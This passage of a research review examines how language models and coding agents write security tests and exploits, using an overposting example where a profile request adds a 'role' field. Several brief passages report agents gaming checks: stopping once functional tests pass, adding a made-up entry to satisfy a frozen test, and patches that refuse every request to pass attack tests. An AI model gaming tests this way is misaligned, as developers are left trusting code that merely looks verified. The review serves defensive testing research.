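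Human-written tests seem to have the same bias. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research for this but didn't measure human tests themselves. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites another study, which found that students and developers often concentrate on common paths and neglect edge cases and failures. A model that omits the extra-field test may therefore be no worse than a human developer.

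### Security tests in agents' working sessions

In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked directly at whether agents test for security while they write code. They compared GPT-5.6-Sol with a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on the SusVibes tasks, which don't mention the vulnerability to avoid. They studied the trajectory of each attempt, a full record of the agent's messages, commands, results and edits.

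GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the trajectories for three behaviours. Planning meant identifying a specific risk and saying what to do about it. Coding meant adding a protection to the application itself. Testing meant writing or running a check of a particular security property, or deliberately trying an attack, but running the project's whole test suite didn't count as testing.

In a second pass, GPT-5.6-Sol compared each action with the real fix, its security tests and the description of the vulnerability. An action counted as "target-aligned" if it addressed the same security property. The labelling model wasn't told which agent had produced a trajectory or whether its code was secure. Automatic checks confirmed that the quoted evidence existed, but couldn't confirm that the labels were right.

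On tasks where both agents wrote working code, GPT-5.6-Sol performed all three target-aligned behaviours more often than Qwen. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for the hidden risk. Some agents therefore test for the right vulnerability without being told what it is, but how often they do so varies a lot between models.

Wang and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each target-aligned behaviour and secure code. A correlation of 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

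| Behaviour | GPT-5.6-Sol compared with Qwen on the same tasks | GPT-5.6-Sol's secure and insecure solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.497 | 0.285 |
| Coding | 0.652 | 0.469 |
| Testing | 0.186 | 0.199 |

The first column of figures shows whether an agent that led by more in a behaviour on a task also led by more in security. The second comes from 166 working solutions by GPT-5.6-Sol alone. Testing is the weakest predictor of secure code in both columns.

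A low correlation between writing tests and passing the benchmark's security tests would not show that testing barely helps. Adding the right protection should correlate highly with passing because the two are almost the same thing. A test improves the code only if it fails and the agent then repairs the fault, so a good test changes nothing when the agent has already written safe code.

Rare behaviours also tend to have low correlations, even when they work perfectly. Suppose an agent writes 100 working solutions, 30 of which are secure. It tests for the right vulnerability in 10, and all 10 are secure:

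```text
              secure   insecure
tested          10         0
not tested      20        70

correlation = (10 × 70 − 0 × 20) / √(10 × 90 × 30 × 70) = 0.51
```

If the agent had tested only three solutions and all three were secure, the correlation would fall to 0.27.

The estimates are also uncertain. For GPT-5.6-Sol's own solutions, the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.36 for testing and from 0.30 to 0.61 for coding. The true correlation for testing could be close to zero or much closer to the one for coding. The correlations don't show what caused what either, since an agent might test more on tasks it finds difficult.

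When Wang and colleagues counted every security test, relevant or not, the correlation with secure code was negative (−0.194). They caution that this doesn't show that irrelevant tests do harm, because task difficulty may explain it. But it does make the number of security tests a poor guide to whether an agent found the actual problem. On the profile page, an agent might check that strangers can't edit the account and that a script in the bio doesn't run. Both tests are sensible, but both would pass even if members could still promote themselves.

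### Tests that accept whatever the code does

The best-supported explanation for happy-path bias is that models treat the code they are shown as a description of correct behaviour. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) measured this in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, using 318 methods from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs and their fixes. Eleven models wrote tests after seeing either the buggy or the fixed version of each method, and the researchers ran every test on both versions.

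They call a test misguided if it passes on the buggy code and fails on the fixed code. An effective test does the opposite. One method was supposed to compare the contents of two pieces of text, but the buggy version returned false if Java stored them as different types. Given this version, a model wrote a test that required the wrong answer.

| What the model saw | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
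|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| A description that the model wrote from the buggy code | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Buggy code and that description | 3.80% | 3.17% |

The share of effective tests almost tripled when models saw the fixed code. This fits the BlindSpotEval results, since a fix often contains the condition that needs testing. The extra-field test is most useful to a developer who still has the vulnerable profile handler, but that code has the least in it to prompt a model to write the test.

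Most tests neither exposed the bug nor required the buggy behavior. About 94% of the tests that passed on the buggy code also passed on the fixed version. For overposting, a test that required the bug would send `"role": "admin"` and expect the change to succeed, while an ordinary test would never send `role`. The Defects4J results suggest that the ordinary test is much more likely.

Models that wrote many effective tests from fixed code also tended to write many misguided tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two counts. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen suggest that models which understand code better also follow its mistakes more closely. They tested models from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

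Giving the model a description helped only if the model no longer saw the code. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *LLM-Based Test Generation*, that a description written from buggy code still depends on that code. An accurate description of the vulnerable handler would be "updates the user's record with the fields in the request", which doesn't indicate that `role` needs protection.

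Some test generators make the problem worse by keeping only tests that pass. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes an experiment with such a generator on 145 pull requests from the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. The researchers inserted artificial faults before generating the tests. Between 8% and 17% of the generated tests enforced a fault, while 2.4% to 4.8% revealed one. The researchers then tracked 2,480 pairs, each consisting of a fault and a test that enforced it, through later changes to the projects. At the end, 83% to 91% of these tests still accepted the fault, and almost none detected it.

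Given the vulnerable handler, a generator with this rule would throw away a correct extra-field test and keep the happy-path tests.

### Other possible causes

A model that writes both the handler and its tests may make the same omission twice, as Cook warned about programmers. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen cite earlier work in which a model alternated between writing code and tests, and tests based on faulty code could reinforce the fault. The model may have repeated its own oversight, or reading the faulty code may have misled it. The bugs in Defects4J misled the models even though people wrote them, so asking a second model to write the tests may help little if it reads the same handler. A clearer experiment would give the feature description, without the code, to both the model that wrote the handler and a different one, then compare their tests.

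Prompts that name only features may also steer models towards the happy path. In the pull requests that Banik and colleagues studied, 18.2% of test changes in feature work had strong oracles, compared with 24.9% in work focused on tests and 25.6% in bug fixes. The tasks and projects differed, so the wording of the request may not be the reason for the gap.

BlindSpotEval gives better evidence because it changed the prompts while keeping the models and functions the same. Asking for a plan that included inputs and exceptions raised GPT-5.4's coverage of null inputs from 33% to 66%, and Gemini-3.6-flash's from 31% to 62%. Gemma-4-31B improved less, from 22% to 33%. So at least some of the omissions come from the prompt rather than from inability. However, a null input is easier to think of than a protected field, because testing it doesn't require knowing who may change which fields.

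Training data is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is weaker. Models learn from public code, including human test suites that favour normal inputs. *Impact of Code Context and Prompting Strategies on Automated Unit Test Generation* (2025) attributes overlooked edge cases to bias in training data but doesn't measure the connection. Milanese and colleagues found little structural difference between tests in pull requests with and without agents. This is consistent with agents imitating their training data, but they could also have copied the style of the project they were working on. In the most relevant experiment, Wang and colleagues made security testing more common in Qwen by training it on examples that included security plans and tests. This shows that training examples can change how often a model tests security, but not that human test suites are the reason models tend to leave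 those tests out.

Training rewards could have a similar effect. Developers often train coding agents by rewarding solutions that pass functional tests. The vulnerable and allowlist handlers earn the same reward, so writing an extra-field test takes more steps without increasing the agent's reward. Wang and colleagues observe that most training methods for coding agents aim at completing the feature. They interpret the insecure trajectories as cases where the agent stopped once its functional tests passed. Banik and colleagues offer a related explanation for weak oracles, that training rewards code that looks like a test more than it rewards reasoning about what the program should do. Neither group varied the reward while keeping everything else the same, so this remains a hypothesis.

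### When model-written tests do better than human ones

The strongest evidence that models' tests are not generally weak comes from Vathana and colleagues, who used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write tests for 29 real bugs in open-source Python projects. A test caught a bug if it failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one. The model's tests caught 20 of the bugs (69%), while the projects' existing human-written tests caught five (17%).

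Coverage would not have predicted this result. Across all 52 tasks in the study, 23 of which had no historical bug, the model's tests covered 88.5% of lines and the human tests covered 84.8%. The model's tests also tried an average of five inputs each, compared with three for the human tests.

One of the functions, from the video downloader youtube-dl, converts the times in subtitle files to seconds. The human test tried ordinary values such as `"3.5"` and `"7s"`, along with an empty string and `"abc"`. The model also tried `".5s"` and `"10..5s"`, formats that the function didn't handle, which shows that a model can produce unusual inputs.

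But the model's prompt could include the description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, whereas people had written the existing tests before the bug was known or without reference to it. In the youtube-dl example, the model's comments describe the suspected bug and include a prediction that the test will fail on the buggy version. Vathana and colleagues say that the model's advantage disappears without such information, although they measured bug detection only for the 29 cases where the model had it. They also used only one model and did not give human testers the same information.

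The result therefore supports using models to write a regression test after someone has found a flaw. For the profile page, the equivalent help would be a bug report that members can make themselves administrators, or the patch that adds the allowlist, but a model writing the first version of the page has neither.

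## What models produce when asked for attack tests

The youtube-dl result suggests that a model can write a good test once someone has described the bug. Several research groups have asked models to write attacks. Many of the tests were sound, and some were better than tests by human experts. But the groups gave their models very different material. One model had a public report of a vulnerability and could run the developers' fix, while another had only an API specification and a running service. A good test written with the fix at hand is weak evidence that a model would think, unprompted, of adding `role` to a profile update.

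### How AutoBaxBuilder writes an exploit

AutoBaxBuilder, the pipeline that von Arx and colleagues used to create AutoBaxBench, doesn't start from a known vulnerability. GPT-5 runs the pipeline and works from an OpenAPI specification. Four models, including GPT-5, each write a backend that follows the specification. GPT-5 also writes functional tests, and at least one backend must pass them all before the pipeline continues. The working backends are called reference solutions. The pipeline then goes through these steps:

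1. GPT-5 reads the specification and each reference solution, and lists possible vulnerabilities from a fixed set of weakness classes.
2. For each class, it plans an attack in words. It compares the plan with the specification, then corrects or drops a plan that doesn't comply.
3. It turns the plan into an exploit in Python. Helper functions let the exploit read and write files on the server, query the database and monitor memory use.
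4. The pipeline runs the exploit on a reference solution. GPT-5 reads the solution's code and the logs, and decides whether the exploit gave the right answer.
5. If the exploit correctly found a vulnerability, GPT-5 patches the solution. If it correctly found nothing, GPT-5 adds the vulnerability to the solution.
6. The pipeline runs the exploit on the altered solution. It keeps the exploit only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the safe one.

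If the exploit gives a wrong answer, GPT-5 revises or discards it, and the pipeline switches to another reference solution. The pipeline drops an exploit after five unsuccessful rounds.

When GPT-5 alters a solution, it receives only the solution and a description of the vulnerability, not the exploit. If it had the exploit, it could write a "vulnerable" version designed to trigger it, and the comparison would prove nothing. The altered solution must also still pass the functional tests.

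In the badge generator example mentioned earlier, the service draws a small image containing a label that the user supplies. GPT-5 flagged the possibility that an attacker could hide a script in the label. Its exploit sent a quotation mark followed by an `onload` instruction, which a browser could run if the service copied the text unchanged. One reference solution neutralised the quotation mark, so the exploit detected no flaw, and GPT-5 classified this as correct. GPT-5 then removed the protection, the exploit detected the flaw, and the pipeline kept the exploit.

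For the same service, GPT-5 also wrote an exploit to exhaust the server's memory with large requests. The exploit found nothing, but for three rounds GPT-5 continued to classify this as a failure to detect a real vulnerability. The exploit's code grew from 4,933 to 6,109 characters, and the pipeline dropped it after the fifth round.

### The same check on the profile handler

The running example already has the two versions this check needs, the vulnerable handler and the allowlist handler. Suppose a model writes five candidate exploits to test whether members can make themselves administrators. Each logs in as user 42, sends one request and checks for a particular sign of a vulnerability.

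| Request | Sign of a vulnerability | Vulnerable handler | Allowlist handler | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds `"role": "admin"` | The stored role is "admin" | Flagged | Cleared | Yes |
| Adds `"role": "admin"` | The response contains "admin" | Cleared | Cleared | No |
| Adds `"role": "admin"` | The response code is 200 | Flagged | Flagged | No |
| Adds `"user_role": "admin"` | The stored role is "admin" | Cleared | Cleared | No |
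| Sends a very long `bio` | The response code is 200 | Flagged | Flagged | No |

The check removes the exploit with the wrong field name and the one that reads only the response. It also removes every happy-path test, because the two handlers treat those requests the same way.

The outcome depends on how the model patches the handler, though. If the patched version rejects extra fields with a 400 response instead of dropping them, the third exploit in the table flags the vulnerable handler, which returns 200, and clears the patched one. The pipeline therefore keeps the exploit. On other people's code, that exploit would wrongly flag every safe handler that drops the extra field and saves the rest.

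AutoBaxBuilder made a similar mistake in a login scenario. Its exploit sent a malformed email address and expected a 422 response, which many backends return. The specification also allowed 401, so the exploit flagged correct backends that returned 401. To avoid this, a developer can run each overposting test on three handlers: the vulnerable one, a safe one that drops the field and a safe one that refuses the request.

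A test can also pass the check without being thorough. An exploit that adds only `role` can distinguish the two handlers but leaves the other four protected fields untested.

### How good the exploits were

Von Arx and colleagues ran the pipeline on the 28 BaxBench scenarios, for which security experts had already written exploits. GPT-5 had no web access, and its training data ended before BaxBench came out, so it couldn't copy the experts' work. The pipeline produced 71 exploits. One of the researchers checked them all by hand and found only one unsound. In 11 scenarios, GPT-5 tested the same vulnerability as the experts but more thoroughly, for instance by trying more kinds of input. In six, it covered classes of weakness that the experts' exploits didn't.

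The single unsound exploit probably understates the problem. The resource-exhaustion exploits that the researchers left out of their main results were often unreliable, whether GPT-5 or the experts had written them. In a separate review, three of the researchers and a colleague rated exploits from 12 scenarios. They judged the exploit sound in 97% of their ratings, but thought it would catch most vulnerable code in only 71%. Their agreement rate on that second judgement was 23%.

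Among 2,227 programs that passed both sets of functional tests, the model's exploits flagged more than twice as many as the experts' exploits did. Most of the extra flags are probably real vulnerabilities, because the reviewers found few of the exploits unsound. But the model's exploits missed 164 programs that the experts' exploits flagged.

GPT-5 had usually identified the right kind of vulnerability. For 74% of the 164 programs, it had proposed a suitable exploit, but the pipeline discarded it during refinement because the exploit didn't reliably distinguish safe code from vulnerable code. For another 18%, the pipeline kept an exploit that didn't work on that particular program. GPT-5 had not identified the vulnerability at all for 9%.

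The most commonly missed flaw was storing passwords without protection. The experts detected it by reading the database. GPT-5 never suggested doing so, although one of its helper functions searched a database for passwords. An exploit that only sends requests can't easily detect the flaw, since users can log in whether or not the backend protects their passwords. The pipeline may have discarded so many good ideas because, without the database check, the exploit gave the same result on both versions.

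The profile handlers pose the same problem because neither returns `role`. A model could add the right field to test for overposting but still discard a working exploit if it compared only the responses. A pipeline for finding overposting should therefore have the model check the stored record before it rules out the vulnerability.

### Starting from a known vulnerability

*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with vulnerabilities that developers have found and fixed. Two agents divide the work so that the tests don't simply copy the fix.

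The first agent can search the web for public information about the vulnerability but can't see the project's code. It writes down what an attacker must not be able to achieve, where the attacker's input enters, and several ways to attempt the attack. It also lists differences between correct programs that the tests should ignore. It doesn't list defences, because naming one could lead the tests to require it. For overposting on the profile page, its description might look like this:

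| Part of the description | Example |
|---|---|
| Invariant | A member's profile update never changes their role |
| Where input enters | The JSON body of the profile request |
| Ways to attack | Add `role` at the top level, inside a nested object, or before an invalid email address |
| Differences to ignore | Whether the handler drops the field or refuses the request, and the wording of any error |

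The second agent receives this description, the feature request and the vulnerable code, and writes a test for each way to attack. It can apply the developers' fix to see whether its tests pass, although it is told not to base assertions on the fix. A separate process then runs the tests on both versions. It accepts them only if both runs finish without errors and at least one test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one.

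Unlike AutoBaxBuilder, AuraForge uses a fix from the project's developers, so it doesn't rely on a model to judge which version is safe. But it can create tests only for vulnerabilities that somebody has already found.

Wang and colleagues compared AuraForge's tests with those that developers had written for the same fixes. Two coding agents attempted 347 of the tasks and produced 2,450 working solutions, which both sets of tests then graded:

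| Test author | Vulnerable solutions caught | Safe solutions wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 98.3% | 16.7% |
| AuraForge | 98.6% | 2.8% |

The first column of percentages is probably too high for both sets of tests. The two sets agreed on 2,271 solutions, and the researchers assumed those verdicts were correct, so vulnerable code that both sets missed counted as safe. For the other 179 solutions, a model wrote and ran its own attack, and the researchers checked a sample of its decisions. The difference in wrong rejections is more reliable because it comes entirely from those 179 solutions.

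Most of the solutions that the developers' tests wrongly rejected failed because the tests required a detail of the original fix. In Keras, a machine learning library, a malicious model file could run code when someone loaded it. The developers' test required an error containing the phrase "arbitrary code execution". One agent's solution refused the file with different wording, and another loaded it in a restricted way that prevented the code from running. Both solutions were safe but failed the test. AuraForge instead put harmless code in a file and checked whether it ran. A test that sends an extra field and requires a 400 response makes the same mistake as the developers' test if a safe handler may also drop the field.

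In another case, the developers' test covered only a logged-out attacker. Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, let people link a company login to an existing account, and the test tried to link somebody else's. Four agent solutions blocked this but checked only that someone was logged in, so any user could still take over another user's account. AuraForge ran the attack while logged in as a different user and caught all four. On the profile page, a test that sends `"role": "admin"` without logging in would similarly pass on a handler that lets every member become an administrator.

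AuraForge's tests missed 25 vulnerable solutions. In 14 cases, the test couldn't have observed the vulnerability, often because it replaced part of the program with a stand-in. For example, a program can be vulnerable because it follows a redirect to another address, but the test used a fake web client that never followed redirects. The equivalent mistake for overposting would be to replace the `users` table with a stand-in that has only the three editable columns, so that the role in the real table would never change, whatever the handler did.

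### Tests that search the code

A test can pass the vulnerable-versus-patched check without attacking anything. Wu and colleagues discovered this when they built the Last Secure Code Benchmark from a collection of public vulnerabilities that already came with tests. Many of the security tests searched the program's text for a word or an error message from the fix. Such a test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, as the check requires, but it would also pass on this handler:

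```python
# EDITABLE = {"display_name", "bio", "email"}

def update_profile(request):
    user = User.get(request.session["user_id"])
    for field, value in request.json.items():
        # if field in EDITABLE:
        setattr(user, field, value)
    user.save()
    return public_profile(user)
```

The allowlist appears only in comments, which Python ignores, so the handler is as vulnerable as before. A test that searches the source code for `if field in EDITABLE` would still pass.

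The researchers used Qwen3.8-Max as a coding agent to replace the tests for all 226 selected vulnerabilities. The agent could run its tests on both the vulnerable and the fixed program. They instructed it to attack the program from outside, as a real attacker would, and to check what the program did. The functional and security tests had to use the same entry point, so a solution that blocked the attack by switching off the feature would fail the functional tests.

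For 215 of the 226 vulnerabilities, the functional tests passed on both versions, while the security tests failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the fixed one. Five security experts then reviewed the tests and widened those that were too narrow. The 95% success rate measures how well a model can turn a known vulnerability into a test when it can check its work against the answer.

Wu and colleagues also added a control that anyone can use. They pasted every line of the fix into the vulnerable code as a comment, as in the handler above. If the security tests passed on this code, the tests were checking its text instead of attacking the program, so the researchers dropped that version of the task.

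### Declared and undeclared fields

None of these checks suggests adding a field. A test for overposting has to send a field that the API's description doesn't list as an input, and some methods discourage or prevent this.

AutoBaxBuilder instructs GPT-5 to treat the specification as authoritative and not to assume that a parameter, endpoint or feature exists if it isn't listed there. This rule is a sensible way to stop a model from inventing parts of an application, but it also makes GPT-5 less likely to try adding `role`, because the profile page's specification would list only `display_name`, `bio` and `email` as inputs. GPT-5 could still try the attack if another operation returns `role`, since the specification then shows that the field exists. It also broke the rule at least once, when it wrote an exploit for an undocumented address that one reference solution happened to provide.

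The framework may also make GPT-5 less likely to find the flaw. The reference solutions use FastAPI, which normally checks request bodies with Pydantic, and Pydantic drops undeclared fields by default. GPT-5 looks for vulnerabilities partly by reading these solutions, so it would rarely encounter a handler that saves the whole body. Von Arx and colleagues found that the framework can affect which weaknesses the exploits cover. The exploits found code injection in 4% of working programs when the reference solutions used the JavaScript framework Fastify, but they found none in the same programs when the solutions used FastAPI or Go's Gin framework.

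In *RESTifAI*, Kogler, Ehrhart and colleagues (2025) describe a testing tool they developed with a hotel software company. The tool can't add an undeclared field to a request. Its model receives an OpenAPI specification and a running service, but no source code or known vulnerability. The tool first finds a sequence of valid requests that succeeds, then replaces some of the valid values with invalid ones and expects a 4xx response. Some replacements break the specification, such as a number where it requires text. Others break a business rule that the model guesses. For example, the tool found that the company's inventory service accepted a date range that ended before it began.

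For the profile page, RESTifAI might send `{"display_name": 42}` or an email address without an "@". It changes only fields that were in the successful request, so it would never add `role`. These tests can find faults in the handler's input checks, but both profile handlers would respond to them the same way.

If the specification mistakenly listed `role` as an input, RESTifAI might guess that a member can't choose "admin" and generate a test that sends it and expects a 4xx response. The test would fail on the vulnerable handler, which returns 200. But it would also fail on a safe handler that drops the field and returns 200, because RESTifAI checks only the response code.

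Guessing the rules also produces many false alarms. Kogler and colleagues had experts review the 70 tests that failed on two of the company's services. They classified 13 failures as bugs, 18 as possible improvements, and 39 as the result of invalid tests. Thirty of the invalid tests were for the inventory service, where they blamed business rules missing from the API's description.

A model can also write tests before any code or API exists. In *Towards Leveraging LLMs to Generate Abstract Penetration Test Cases from Software Architecture*, Jafari, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave GPT and Gemini models a description of a system's components and connections. The models produced outlines of attacks, each with a threat, a weakness, the component where the attacker gets in and the component the attacker wants to reach. In one example system, a technician repairs machines through a terminal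 but is not normally allowed to read the machines' logs. A test case might describe an attacker who steals the technician's login to reach those logs.

Experts judged up to 93% of the outlines useful and 86% correct. The outlines can't be run as tests, so these figures measure whether they make sense. For the profile page, an outline might say that a member could use the profile handler to gain extra rights in the `users` table. A tester would still have to work out that the attack needs a `role` field in the request.

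The methods therefore differ both in what the model knew and in which fields its tests could send:

| Method | What the model had | Fields that its tests can send |
|---|---|---|
| AutoBaxBuilder | Specification, working programs and weakness classes | Mainly declared fields, because the instructions discourage others |
| AuraForge | Public vulnerability report, vulnerable code and a fix to run | Any field that the known attack needs |
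| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Vulnerable and fixed programs | Any field that the known attack needs |
| RESTifAI | Specification and running service | Declared fields with invalid values |
| Jafari and colleagues | Architecture description and weakness catalogue | None, because the outlines contain no requests |

The closest example to an extra-field test comes from AuraForge and involves defu, a JavaScript library that fills in missing settings by merging objects. An attacker could include a key named `__proto__`, which JavaScript treats specially, and make `isAdmin` read as true on the merged object. As with overposting, defu copied a key it should have left out.

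The developers' test put the malicious key in the first object. One agent's solution blocked that attack but remained vulnerable when the key was in the second object. AuraForge wrote 37 tests that tried the key in every position, and eight failed on this solution. A model can therefore write a thorough test with an unexpected key, but here the public report had described the attack, so the model didn't have to think of the key itself.

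### Attacks that fail for unrelated reasons

As the extra-field tests showed, an attack can fail even when the application is vulnerable. The results of AXE, a system of agents that tries to confirm reported vulnerabilities, show how often this could happen. In *AXE*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 40 web applications with serious known vulnerabilities. They gave it the weakness class, the location of the suspected code, the full source code and a running copy of the application, but not the public description of the vulnerability, the fix or an existing exploit.

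AXE works in rounds. One agent plans an attack, another looks up details in the source code, and a third sends the requests. Because AXE builds requests from the code, it can add any field the code might accept, even if no specification lists it. After each round, a separate program checks for the effects of a successful attack, such as changed data or extra privileges. The planning agent uses the result to revise its next attempt.

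AXE succeeded on 12 of the 40 applications (30%) within five attempts. A single agent with the same information succeeded on 17.5%, and existing tools, which had neither the source code nor the report, succeeded on 10%. All 40 applications were vulnerable, so a test that passed whenever AXE's attack failed would have passed on 28 vulnerable applications. Sajadi and colleagues instead treat a failed attack as inconclusive and leave the report for a person to review.

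They explain that first attempts often fail because the request is incomplete, the attacker hasn't logged in, or the application requires a value that the agent hasn't discovered. For example, a vulnerable sign-up form's server might reject a request containing `"role": "admin"` only because the request lacks a security token. A test that checks only that no new administrator was created would pass despite the vulnerability.

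Wu and colleagues found an extreme case of this problem. They ran 762 candidate tasks with an agent that did nothing, which should have failed both the functional and the security tests. In eight tasks it didn't fail both, mostly because the application couldn't start without the missing code. Every attack failed because the application wasn't running, so the security tests passed. They removed those tasks and the scenarios they belonged to.

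For the sign-up form, the remedy is the control request described earlier:

```python
def test_signup_cannot_set_role():
    reset_database()
    control = sign_up(email="ana@example.com")
    assert control.status_code == 201
    assert find_user("ana@example.com")["role"] == "member"

    sign_up(email="bea@example.com", role="admin")
    user = find_user("bea@example.com")
    assert user is None or user["role"] == "member"
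```

`sign_up` fetches a new token and fills in the other required fields, and `find_user` reads the stored row. The last line passes whether the handler refuses the second request or creates an ordinary member.

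## Whether attack tests lead to safer generated code

A coding agent can run attack tests on its own code and repair what fails, or researchers can use the tests to train a model to write safer code. Both approaches have raised security scores, but much of the gain came from getting more programs to work at all. None of the main results measures overposting separately.

### Freezing the tests before writing the code

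A model that has read buggy code writes fewer tests that expose the bug, as the Defects4J experiments showed. Writing the tests first avoids this problem. In October 2026, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, described SecGent, a system that works in this order:

1. A model reads the task and describes an insecure way to program it. SecGent uses the description to search 944 entries from the CWE catalogue and selects the five most relevant.
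2. A testing agent reads the task and the five entries, then writes one functional test and one security test, each of which can make several checks. SecGent confirms that the tests are well formed and freezes them.
3. A coding agent writes the program. It receives the five entries but not the tests.
4. SecGent runs the tests. If one fails, the coding agent sees the error messages and proposes a repair. It gets at most two attempts.
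5. SecGent keeps a repair only if it passes a test that the previous version failed and still passes any test that the previous version passed.

Freezing the tests also makes the last step meaningful, because both versions run against the same tests. If the agent could edit a test between attempts, it could remove a failure by weakening an assertion.

A pass shows only that the program behaved correctly in the cases tested. To test the profile page for extra fields, SecGent would have to retrieve CWE-915 as one of its five entries, and the testing agent would have to choose it over the other four. In the experiments, the five entries included the relevant weakness for 89% of tasks. If the agent chose another weakness, such as cross-site scripting, a handler that saves `role` could pass.

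### What the repairs changed

Al Mamun and Uddin evaluated SecGent on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short programming tasks in five languages. CWEval has its own functional and security tests, which SecGent never sees. The table shows how often three of the five models wrote a program that passed both kinds:

| Model | Task description only | SecGent without repairs | SecGent with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
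| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2% | 89.4% | 92.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 49.9% | 72.3% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 54.6% | 65.0% | 66.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the weakness descriptions and accompanying instructions, before any test ran. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, these accounted for 8.2 of the 10.9 percentage points of improvement.

The repairs mainly fixed ordinary bugs. Across all five models, SecGent kept 291 repairs, and 71 turned a program that failed CWEval's tests into one that passed both the functional and security tests. In 66 of those 71 cases, the original program hadn't worked. CWEval counts a program that doesn't build as insecure, so fixing a build error can raise the security score even if the program never contained a security mistake. Only ten repairs improved security without improving functionality.

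Another 11 repairs damaged programs that had passed both kinds of test. In one case, the functional test wrongly required a folder's own name to appear in a list of its contents. Because the test was frozen, the coding agent couldn't correct it and added a made-up entry to pass. In two others, the repaired program rejected every web header value that contained a space. The functional test used only `en-US`, which has no space, so it missed the problem.

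Al Mamun and Uddin also compared SecGent with the coding agent Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 for both. On 48 of the tasks, Claude Code passed both the functional and security tests 86.7% of the time when asked only for working code. Asking for security as well raised this to only 87.9%, because the security score rose from 87.1% to 91.2% but the functional score fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. SecGent passed both 93.3% of the time. It differs from Claude Code in several ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of frozen tests alone.

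Some of the benefit of a repair loop may come from simply asking a model to look at its code again. In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had coding assistants compare their login code with official guidelines, list what was missing and revise it. The loop ran no tests, but it produced more complete protection than including the same guidelines in the original request.

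### Detect-Repair-Verify

Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, tried a repair loop on larger programs. ChatGPT had written versions of a website for managing courses in PHP, JavaScript and Python. In each round, a model reported a vulnerability and wrote a patch, then the benchmark's own functional tests and exploits checked the result. The model had up to four rounds. These are the results for ChatGPT-5:

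| What the model had to repair | Cases | Works and withstands attacks after one round | After up to four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole project | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A version built for one stage of the requirements | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| One known vulnerability | 20 | 17 | 20 |

A second model, GLM-5, attempted only the known vulnerabilities and went from 18 to 20. Repeated rounds therefore helped, especially on smaller repairs. But the smaller repairs were also easier because the model received the exploit and the relevant files, while in the other cases it had to find the vulnerabilities itself.

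The PHP project shows how a security score can mislead. From the second round onwards, none of the exploits worked, but the site also failed all its functional tests. The Python project counts as a success after three rounds, although Cheng marks its exploit results with the word "errors". Those attacks may have failed for some reason other than the code being secure.

The course website's specification includes a case where a teaching assistant could use the role-change page to make themselves an administrator. None of the listed exploits tests this case, and none is identified as overposting.

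### Blocking the attack without blocking the user

A repair needs one test to show that the attack fails and another to show that legitimate users still succeed. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, built both into BAC-Bench, a benchmark of 46 real vulnerabilities in six web applications. They require a patch to meet two conditions:

```text
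closure:       the application denies every request that exploits the flaw
preservation:  the application denies no legitimate request that it used to allow
```

Some patches met the first condition by denying access to everyone. The equivalent for the profile page would be this handler:

```python
def update_profile(request):
    return error(403)
```

This handler never changes a protected field. If the five extra-field tests checked only those fields, it would pass all five. The versions shown earlier would catch it because they also require the new display name to appear in the database. Even so, they would miss an allowlist from which a developer had accidentally removed `bio`:

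| Handler | Protected fields stay the same | New name saved | New bio saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves every field | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refuses every update | Yes | No | No |
| Allowlist without `bio` | Yes | Yes | No |
| Complete allowlist | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The functional tests therefore need to cover every field that the user may edit.

SecGent's rule for keeping repairs partly protects against the handler that refuses everything. If the original handler works but saves `role`, a replacement that refuses everything would fail the functional test, so SecGent would reject it. But if the original handler doesn't run, it fails both tests. The replacement would pass the security test and fail no test that the original passed, so SecGent would keep it.

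Liu and colleagues collected patches from ten AI systems and ran both tests on the 2,735 that they could apply and, where necessary, compile:

| | Legitimate use works | Legitimate use fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attack blocked | 1,925 | 169 |
| Attack succeeds | 588 | 53 |

A team that ran only the attack test would accept 2,094 patches, 8% of which would break legitimate use. With only the functional test, it would accept 2,513 patches, 23% of which would leave the application vulnerable.

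Human developers make the same mistakes. OpenEMR, a medical records system, once let patients open other people's appointments. The official fix searched for the requested appointment in a list of the patient's own, but the search returned a position, which is 0 for the first appointment, and PHP treats 0 as false. Patients therefore couldn't open the first appointment in their list, and this second bug lasted almost two years. A test in which a patient opened their only appointment would have caught it.

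The best system, Claude Code, repaired 79% of the vulnerabilities. It received a written description of each vulnerability and attack, and the tests were used only to grade its patches. The result shows that a model can often repair a known access control flaw, but it doesn't show whether feedback from attack tests would help.

BAC-Bench covers operations that a user shouldn't be able to perform and records that belong to someone else, but not forbidden fields in a user's own record. Its definition of a repair would also need a small change for overposting. A safe handler may accept a request and drop `role`, so the first condition would have to check the stored value instead of whether the application denied the request.

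### Training a model to plan and test

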